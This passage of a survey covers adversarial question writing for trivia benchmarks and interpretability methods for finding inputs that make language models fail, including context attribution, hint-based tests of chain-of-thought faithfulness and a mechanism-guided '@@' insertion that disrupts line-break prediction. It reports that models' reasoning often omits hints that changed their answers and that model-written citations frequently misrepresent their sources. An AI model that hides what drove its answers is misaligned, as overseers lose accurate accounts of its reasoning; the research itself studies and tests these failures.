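| Fool Me Twice | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.05 / 1.01 × 1.22 ≈ −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.12 / 1.11 × 1.93 ≈ −0.21 | −0.21 |

The last two columns differ slightly because the paper applies the formula to each question and then averages the results, instead of applying it once to the averages. Rounding in the inputs adds to the difference. The paper's text gives TrickMe's margin as 0.13, but the table's 0.09 fits better because 0.13 would produce a score of about 0.20.

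AdvQA's score is more than twice TrickMe's, partly because of the bonus. AdvQA's κ of 0.93 corresponds to a γ of about 2.7, and TrickMe's κ of 0.56 to a γ of about 0.8. Someone whose skill is one unit above a question's difficulty would answer a typical AdvQA question correctly about 93% of the time, compared with 69% for TrickMe. AdvQA questions are therefore better at separating more skilled people from less skilled ones, which is useful in a test but doesn't by itself make the questions hard for machines.

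### What the score can miss

The discount is meant to catch ambiguous questions, but the formula doesn't do this well. If a question is a coin toss, γ is near zero and every expert has about a 50% chance of answering correctly, so the experts' chances hardly vary and there is almost no discount. The question still scores near zero because skilled models also have about a 50% chance, so the margin disappears. The formula mainly discounts questions that separate the experts by skill.

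The penalty for disagreement among experts is also small. Sung and colleagues discuss a question about the colour of the sky in Ivan Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*, where the official answer is orange but the sky has several colours. People got it right 67% of the time and models 8%, yet its AdvScore was only 0.19. Sung and colleagues attribute the low score to disagreement among experts, but δ, which measures that disagreement, was 0.106, and dividing by 1.106 lowers a score by less than 10%. Most of the reduction must come from a fitted margin much smaller than the raw gap between people and models.

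A question with a wrong official answer can even get a high score. If the writer and the players share a popular misconception and the models answer correctly, the people count as right and the models as wrong. The margin between them is large, the experts agree, and nothing in the formula lowers the score, so only a fact check can catch the error.

The results also depend on who answered the questions. Crowdworkers supplied the human answers for Bamboogle, and only 20% of them could say when the person who gave the "Checkers" speech (Richard Nixon) died. Trivia players might have done much better, which would have raised Bamboogle's score without any change to its questions. The human answers for AdvQA came partly from expert teams. AdvQA's creators also designed the measure and awarded prizes of up to $500 to the writers whose questions scored highest on it, which makes the dataset's first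 place less surprising.

Another weakness is that each player has only one skill. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, replaced it with several:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ rₖ(sₖ − dₖ)))

Here sₖ is the player's skill of type k, dₖ is the question's difficulty for that type, and rₖ is how relevant the type is to the question, with the relevances adding up to 1. Suppose a player has a skill of 2 in history and −1 in science, and both difficulties are 0. The player's chance of answering correctly is 88% on a pure history question and 27% on a pure science question. A model with a single average skill of 0.5 would predict 62% for both.

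This model produced five types of skill when fitted to over 300,000 answers that 155 people and about 70 AI systems gave to ordinary Quizbowl questions. People were better at working out an answer from indirect descriptions, while large language models such as GPT-4 Turbo were better at recalling specific events and places. A set's average therefore depends on its mix of questions, and a set with an AdvScore of zero may still contain many that expose a weakness.

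The same method estimates relevance and difficulty from a question's text, so it can rate a draft that nobody has answered. A writing tool could use it to warn writers that a clue is probably too hard for people, which highlights can't do. Someone would first have to check its estimates on adversarial questions, because the method was trained on ordinary ones.

### From 399 questions to 182

In early trials for AdvQA, crowdworkers often wrote ambiguous or poorly formed questions, so Sung and colleagues recruited five expert writers from the trivia community, who submitted 399 questions. Editors then checked these for four kinds of fault, rather than relying on a formula to remove bad questions.

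| Fault | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | A clue that calls Trump the first woman president | It is false |
| Missing detail | The colour of a flamingo's feathers | They may be white or pink, depending on age |
| Subjective wording | Columbus's most famous ship | People can disagree about fame |
| Several acceptable answers | The last tsar of Russia | His name has several correct forms |

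Editing can fix some of these questions. For example, Sung and colleagues suggest asking which of Columbus's ships supplied the timbers for a fort called La Navidad in northern Haiti, a question with only one answer.

Teams of three or four trivia experts then played against models in eight tournaments and pointed out any remaining bad questions. After these checks, 182 questions were left, or 46% of the submissions. Some of the other 217 may have been removed for reasons besides the four faults, but losing so many questions by experienced writers suggests that a writing tool needs editors as much as good highlights. The automatic filters that Wallace and colleagues applied would have caught none of the examples in the table.

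Quizbowl addresses the last fault by printing acceptable alternative answers with the main one. For a question about ice in *GRACE*, Sung and colleagues also accept "frozen water" and have the moderator ask for a more specific answer if a player says "snow". The writer, a subject editor and a head editor checked every question before any match.

The opposite danger is a question that is sound but too hard for everyone. *AUDITA* (2026), which presents a set of questions about audio recordings, warns that a dataset may be too hard if both people and computers find it very difficult. AdvScore handles this case well because when nobody can answer, people and computers both have a near-zero chance of being correct, so the margin between them and the score are also near zero.

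### How quickly the questions age

A fair question can stop being hard as models improve. To measure this, Sung and colleagues recalculated AdvScore for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding new models as they appeared. TrickMe had the highest score of the four collections in 2020, but its score fell sharply, to 0.13, by 2024. AdvQA's score fell the least. Fool Me Twice and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, which means skilled models were more likely than skilled people to answer correctly.

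This comparison has a weak starting point, because the only 2020 model was DPR, the dense retriever. TrickMe's high initial score therefore measures how hard its questions were for one retrieval system, while later scores mix retrieval with language models. AdvQA's writers worked in 2023, so its scores for earlier years come from models that were already old by then. A fairer comparison would measure each collection's decline from the year its writers finished.

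*GRACE* (Sung et al., February 2025) reported that GPT-4 had high accuracy on TrickMe, another sign that the questions have become less challenging as models have improved. GPT-4 is now far behind the strongest models, so TrickMe is probably even easier for current systems.

Newer questions may not favour people either. Gor and colleagues had writers use the AdvQA method for their June 2025 tournaments. On the three-part bonus questions, human teams working alone were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an AI partner picked at random.

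| Type of bonus question | Share |
|---|---|
| AI more accurate by over 20 percentage points | 45% |
| People and AI about equally accurate | 26% |
| Both below 40% accuracy | 18% |
| People more accurate by over 20 percentage points | 11% |

Only about one question in nine clearly favoured people. This suggests that a writing method that once produced questions favouring people won't necessarily do so against newer models. It isn't a new test of AdvQA, though, because the organisers wanted questions that would challenge both sides and give each something to contribute.

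Updating these measurements takes less work than collecting the questions did. The human answers remain usable, so researchers only have to run new models on the old questions and refit the skills and difficulties. They should also check whether the questions were in a new model's training data.

### Adversarial questions as training data

A collection that no longer works as a test might still help to train better models. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran the largest controlled study of this idea discussed here, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions against BERT, against a similar model, ELECTRA, or with no model. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each. Workers facing a model earned a bonus for every question that fooled it, and these bonuses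 could double their pay.

The groups wrote more than 150,000 questions. To make a fair comparison, Kaushik and colleagues counted how many questions about each passage had fooled BERT. They built three training sets with that number of questions per passage: the questions that had fooled BERT, a random sample of questions from the same adversarial writers, and a random sample from the writers who had no model. The table gives the percentage of questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right after training on each set of about 11,000 questions.

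| Training questions | Questions written against RoBERTa | TriviaQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 21.9% | 37.0% | 34.1% |
| Random, from adversarial writers | 21.3% | 43.3% | 38.1% |
| Random, from writers without a model | 12.8% | 47.0% | 24.4% |

Adversarial training data helped on the *Beat the AI* questions that people had written against RoBERTa and on DROP, an adversarially built collection that often requires arithmetic. It hurt on TriviaQA, an ordinary trivia collection and the closest of the three to Quizbowl. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT instead, ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 outside collections than questions that had fooled BERT, and the difference was more than ten percentage points on 6 of them.

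The questions that had fooled BERT were usually worse for training than a random sample from the same writers. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool the model mattered more than succeeding. Part of the reason may be that other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and keeping the ones a model fails concentrates whatever flaws remain, as in the example of the 100 drafts. The questions that had fooled BERT also covered a narrower range. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of those written without a model began with "when", compared with 103 of those from the adversarial writers and 50 of those that had fooled BERT.

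The experiment collected adversarial questions in a single round. Wallace and colleagues, whose discard rates appear above, ran 20 rounds, each with 550 statements per method, to see whether the benefits took longer to appear. They limited the task to ten paragraphs so that the models could improve quickly. Experts wrote a separate test about the same paragraphs without using a model.

Training on ordinary statements, written without a model, gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the end, training on adversarial statements written against a model that changed after every round gave better results. The model trained this way reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, while people scored 93.2%. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues judged a small number of them better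 value than many ordinary ones.

The advantage was smaller with a different model, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% accuracy after training on the adversarial statements, compared with 83.1% for the ordinary ones. On two outside tests, all the training methods gave about the same accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that adversarial data didn't make models better in general. Many rounds of adversarial data can teach a model more about the material the writers covered, at least when that material is as limited as ten paragraphs.

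Writers in both studies saw what the model answered but not why. Wallace and colleagues suggested adding interpretations in future work, so we don't yet know whether guided writers produce better training data. For Quizbowl, adding the 1,213 adversarially written questions to the training data would probably change little, because they amount to about 1% of the 110,000 questions used to train the second-round systems. It would also spoil them as a test.

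## What can be shown to someone testing today's language models?

The neural model in the Quizbowl tool picked from a fixed list of answers, and its builders could inspect every number inside it. Current language models are usually harder to explain. They answer in free text, sometimes pages long, so the tester has to decide which statement needs explaining. Many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that returns text without the calculations behind it. Many systems also search a collection of documents before a language model writes the answer, so both the retriever and the language model affect the result.

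In this arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system can list the passages it found. The list resembles the evidence panel of the first Quizbowl tool, but it doesn't show which passages affected the answer. In the old retrieval system, the best-matching text determined the answer, whereas a language model may use one of ten retrieved passages, combine several, misread one, or answer from what it learned in training. A writer has to find out which passages mattered before deciding which wording to avoid.

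### Which passages mattered

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) called this problem context attribution and proposed a way to solve it for one answer at a time. A program divides the retrieved text into sources, usually sentences. It then randomly drops each source with a probability of one half and calculates how likely the model would be to write its original answer from what remains. It does this without generating new text, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to the successive words of the original answer. If the tester cares about one statement, the program scores only that statement, leaving the text before it in place.

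After repeating this for several subsets, the program fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does for single words:

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the original answer, and vᵢ is 1 if the program kept source i and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is that source's score, and b is a constant. The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which suits a sum better than a probability because log-odds have no upper or lower limit.

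The program finds the weights by lasso regression, which minimises the squared errors of the fit plus a penalty that grows with the absolute size of the weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the method can work with fewer runs than sources if only a few sources matter. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences, and two of them accounted for most of the effect.

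### A three-source example

Suppose someone asks where Brahms spent the summer he worked on his Haydn variations, and the system answers "Tutzing". It has retrieved a biography that names the town, a page about Tutzing that mentions his stay, and a page about Pohl that mentions neither. Three sources have only eight subsets, so the program can test them all. The Pohl page doesn't change the answer, so four rows are enough to show the results.

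| Sources kept, with or without the Pohl page | Probability of "Tutzing" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Biography and town page | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Biography | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Town page | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 |

Adding the biography changes nothing when the town page is there, and raises the log-odds by 5.89 when it isn't. The average, 2.94, is the biography's weight in an ordinary fit without the penalty. The town page gets the same weight, and the Pohl page gets zero. Leave-one-out would score all three sources zero, because removing any one of them leaves the answer just as likely. Random subsets therefore reveal the kind of redundancy that leave-one-out missed in the two-clue example.

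The weights don't completely reveal that the two passages are redundant. Two passages that each raised the log-odds by 2.94 regardless of the other would get the same weights, but removing one of them would have a large effect. The error of the fit distinguishes these cases, because the weighted sum misses every measured value by 1.47 when the passages are redundant and would fit perfectly if their effects were independent. A display should therefore show the error along with the weights. Liaw and colleagues also warn that fitted surrogate models can fail when pieces of text interact.

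To defeat this system, a writer would have to keep both passages from reaching the model, or word the question so that the model misreads them. The scores identify the passages but not the question words that led the retriever to them. If the retriever matches words, its own scores can identify those words.

### Faster versions, and what they need

ContextCite predicted the effect of removing text well in tests on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, it matched or beat scores based on gradients, attention, text similarity and leave-one-out. But 32 runs after every edit would make a writing tool slow, and later methods try to reduce the number of runs or the computation they require. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by using a smaller model for some of the computation and to discard unpromising sources. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*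 (2025) chooses each subset using scores updated after every run, so it tests sources more often if they look important or remain uncertain.

The largest saving comes from AT2, a method based on the model's attention heads (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025, *Learning to Attribute with Attention*). Attention heads determine how much information from each earlier word reaches the word the model is producing. Some heads focus on relevant text. When a model answered a question about an American football player's shortest field goal, one head focused on the three distances in the match report, while others focused on unrelated words. Averaging all the heads works for some models but fails badly for others. AT2 instead learns a weight for each head by predicting the results of random deletions.

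The tool's builder has to learn these weights only once per model, which takes about 64,000 runs. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as accurate as those from many deletions. AT2 can also score individual words, which would suit a writing tool that updates after each edit.

All these methods need the probabilities of the answer's words, and AT2 also needs the attention weights. A tester with neither can still paste the passages into the prompt, remove one, and ask the question again several times. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *Did the Model Use That?* They counted a piece of information as influential if the model's original answer agreed with it and at most one of four new answers did after they removed it. With ten passages, this takes 40 extra answers. The test also has the same weakness as leave-one-out,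 so it would find neither the biography nor the town page influential.

### Answers from memory

A model can give an answer that appears in a retrieved passage without having used the passage, because it may have learned the same fact in training. To test for this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory.

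When Abbas and colleagues first ran this test, they left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could still read the true year in a heading like "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting the titles roughly halved the measured rates of answering from memory. Across six open models, memory then accounted for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers the researchers could classify. Within the same model family, larger models generally relied on memory more. The rate also depended on how implausible the false date was. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, it was 8.5% when the date moved by two to five years and 17.6% when it moved by more than a century.

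Context attribution did not pick out these cases. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B and measured how often it ranked an answer from memory as less dependent on the passages than an answer taken from them. It scored 0.507, where guessing gives 0.5. ContextCite was not designed for this task, and the result doesn't contradict its success at predicting the effects of deletions. Deleting a passage shows how much it raises the probability of an answer, while changing a fact in the passage tests whether the model answers from the passage or from memory.

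The best signal compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages, and it averaged 0.79 across the six models. But it mostly measured whether the model had learned the fact, which is a poor guide to whether the model relied on it when answering. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without the passages in 220 cases, but it still followed the altered passage in 191 of them.

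A writer can test the model without this signal by making the substitution, which only requires editing the passages and reading the answers. If the model still gives the original date, keeping the passage out of the search results won't make the question harder, and the writer also has to word the question so that the neural network doesn't recognize the fact. Stronger models may detect the change. In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number, the number it had learned in training, and a warning that the source seemed wrong.

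### Citations that the model writes itself

Many systems attach citations to their answers. These look much like a retrieval system's evidence, but the language model selects them as it writes. A citation can therefore fail as an interpretation because the cited page does not support the statement, or because the page supports the statement but did not influence it.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured the first kind of failure in reports that 14 models wrote after searching the web. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements that cited them.

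Part of that gap may come from the scoring. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that it may not have been meant to support. A language model then judged whether the citations supported the sentences and counted uncertain cases as failures. Other measurements are more favourable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On a different benchmark, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

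More searching made the citations worse in the two models that Onweller and colleagues tested for this. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of statements supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were still relevant. Someone testing for factual errors can collect the unsupported statements as failures in their own right. But someone who follows a link to find wording to avoid may be reading a page that the answer didn't come from.

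Checking whether a passage supports an answer doesn't catch the second kind of failure, in which the model answers from memory. In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. Programs that check whether a text supports a statement did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart. In ordinary use, a model that produces the right date from memory can easily find a passage that agrees with it.

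A tester could also ask the model what it relied on. Zhou and colleagues gave eleven frontier models trivia questions together with an answer suggested by the user, and told them to end with a line naming any information their answer depended on. Nine of the models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%.

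Training can improve these statements. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned open models on the models' own answers, changing only the final line to match the result of the removal test. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on influential and non-influential information, rose from 0.49 to 0.86, where guessing scores 0.5. The gains partly carried over to kinds of information left out of the training, but training on users' suggestions alone made the model worse at crediting other sources. The builders of a writing tool could train an open target model this way, but a tester can't do so with a closed one.

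### Written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This is the easiest display for a question writer to use, because it can include a step that the question doesn't state. Suppose a model reads the clue about the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein and writes that this was Pohl, who showed Brahms a theme attributed to Haydn. The writer learns that hiding Pohl's name didn't work and that the link between the post and Pohl is what needs disguising. If the model answers wrongly, its reasoning may show which clue misled it.

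A model may write a plausible chain of thought but get its answer from something else. Researchers test for this with hints. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favours a different option, chosen at random. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably changed its answer, and its reasoning should mention the hint.

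In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tried six kinds of hint on 12 open models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Earlier work found rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a tester who asks for an explanation and sees only the answer may miss most of them. These rates are rough because a keyword search can mistake a passing mention for an acknowledgement. In another comparison by Young, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

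*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes the usual reading of such results and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A chain may leave out one influence and still describe steps that the model used. This is a fair objection to calling the whole chain false, but it is little help to a question writer, who won't know to change the clue that settled the answer if the chain omits it. Planted hints differ from facts in a trivia question, so it is uncertain how often chains omit ordinary clues.

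### Features inside the model

The remaining displays try to show what happens inside the network. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to break the activity down into features that each have one meaning. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, such methods reached models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. One version is the sparse autoencoder, which Park and colleagues used to find concepts in a retriever's vectors. Another, the transcoder, imitates one of the model's processing blocks:

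TC(h) = W₂ φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ ≈ MLP(h)

Here h is the list of numbers that enters the block, and MLP(h) is what the block adds to the model's running calculation. The transcoder multiplies h by a table of weights W₁, adds the constants b₁, and applies the function φ, which sets most of the results to zero. The few nonzero results are the active features. The transcoder then uses a second table, W₂, and the constants b₂ to approximate MLP(h) from these features. A language model usually writes the label for each feature, as one did for Park and colleagues' concepts.

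An attribution graph connects these features for one prompt, from the prompt's words to a possible next word. Each link shows how much one word or feature contributes to another. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes a graph that starts from a single output word and gives each feature its share of that word's score. It uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features can affect every later layer of the model. For the question about the Lincoln Memorial, such a graph might show a strong path from "I Have a Dream" to a feature for Martin Luther King Jr., and only a weak one through features for the building.

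Published graphs have helped explain errors. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), a model evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as −42 instead of −41 because it treated the leading minus sign as a subtraction from −1. The researchers found a feature connected with multiplication, strengthened it, and got the right result. A test writer could use this finding to try other expressions with a minus sign before a bracket.

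Other graphs are less useful for writing adversarial examples. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* includes a failed mathematics problem in which most of the influence came from the marker that opens the text, which a writer can't reword, and very little came from the reasoning in the prompt. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) found that graphs of correct answers tended to be deeper and better connected than graphs of answers unfaithful to the retrieved text. A tool could use the shape of the graph to warn that an answer is doubtful, but a writer can't tell from the shape what to change.

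### From a mechanism to a new mistake

In one published case, researchers used their understanding of an internal mechanism to construct inputs that caused new errors. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a language model places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. Attribution graphs helped the researchers identify features that represent this count, and they found attention heads that compute it by attending to the previous line break.

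The researchers then checked what else these heads respond to in a wider range of text. In records of changes to computer code, the heads sometimes attended to earlier "@@" symbols, which mark the start of a changed section. The researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line. The heads shifted some of their attention to the symbols, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. The insertion also caused mistakes when the prompt explicitly asked the model to compare lengths.

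To see whether any odd symbols would do this, the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few, mostly connected with code or punctuation that separates items, disrupted the prediction badly. The strings that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt it more, which supports the explanation.

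This is a good example of how knowing a mechanism can suggest an input few people would think of. Trial and error might have found it too, as with the phrases Mudrakarta and colleagues built from attributions, but someone would first have needed a reason to try short strings of symbols. The analysis also took specialists a lot of work. Before testing the features on artificial texts, they had found dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks but could not tell from examples how these differed.

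### Features that change with a synonym

A writer who edits a question needs the display to remain meaningful from one draft to the next. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested this for sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which they call interpretable replacement networks, in five families of small open models. They recorded the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence, then measured overlap by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either.

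Replacing a single word with a synonym gave an average overlap across a model's layers of 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model and the type of replacement network, which means roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed the same. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the range fell to between 0.13 and 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 features.

Ladner and Althoff also used formal verification, which proves a limit for every point in a region instead of testing a sample. For a given layer, the region contains the internal states produced by different rewordings and all the states between them. A transcoder passes with tolerance δ if none of its output numbers differs from the model's by more than δ anywhere in the region. They also searched the region for states with large differences, which gives a lower bound on the largest difference. In GPT-2, both the proved upper bound and this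 lower bound rose in the later layers. Because the lower bound rose too, the increase can't be due only to loose proofs, and the transcoders in those layers are less accurate.

Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders with this test in mind reduced the proved maximum by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could only guarantee that two or three of the 20 leading features would survive a rewording. They attribute this partly to the model, which changed its predicted next word after 21% of the single-synonym edits. A changed feature list may therefore accurately reflect a model that reacts strongly to small changes. These guarantees cover one layer at a time in small models and may not describe larger models well.

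Feature labels apply only to the exact wording that the question writer analyzed. If the feature for a clue disappears after an edit, the writer may have disguised the clue, or may only have changed how the replacement network represents the text. Planning several edits from one graph is therefore as risky as planning them from one set of word highlights.

### Choosing a display

| Display | Access needed | Cost | Faithfulness | Does it suggest an edit? |
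|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context attribution | Passages and word probabilities; AT2 also needs attention weights | About 32 runs per answer, or less than one once AT2 has its weights | Predicts deletions well but can miss answers from memory | Yes: it identifies passages whose wording to avoid |
| Model-written citations | The answer | Almost nothing | Often unsupported, and a supporting page may have had no influence | Sometimes, if the cited page was the real source |
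| Written reasoning | The reasoning text | The time to generate and read it | Omitted 10% to 60% of influential hints in 12 open models | Often: it can name the step to disguise |
| Features and attribution graphs | The model's internals and a trained replacement network | Expensive training and expert analysis | Approximate, and sensitive to small rewordings | Rarely without further experiments |

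With a closed model, the tester's practical options are often citations and written reasoning. The tester can treat either as a list of guesses and check each one by removing the clue or passage it names and asking again. Checking five guesses four times each, to allow for variation between runs, takes 20 short answers, which is less work than most of the methods above. If removing single items has no effect, the tester should also try removing pairs.
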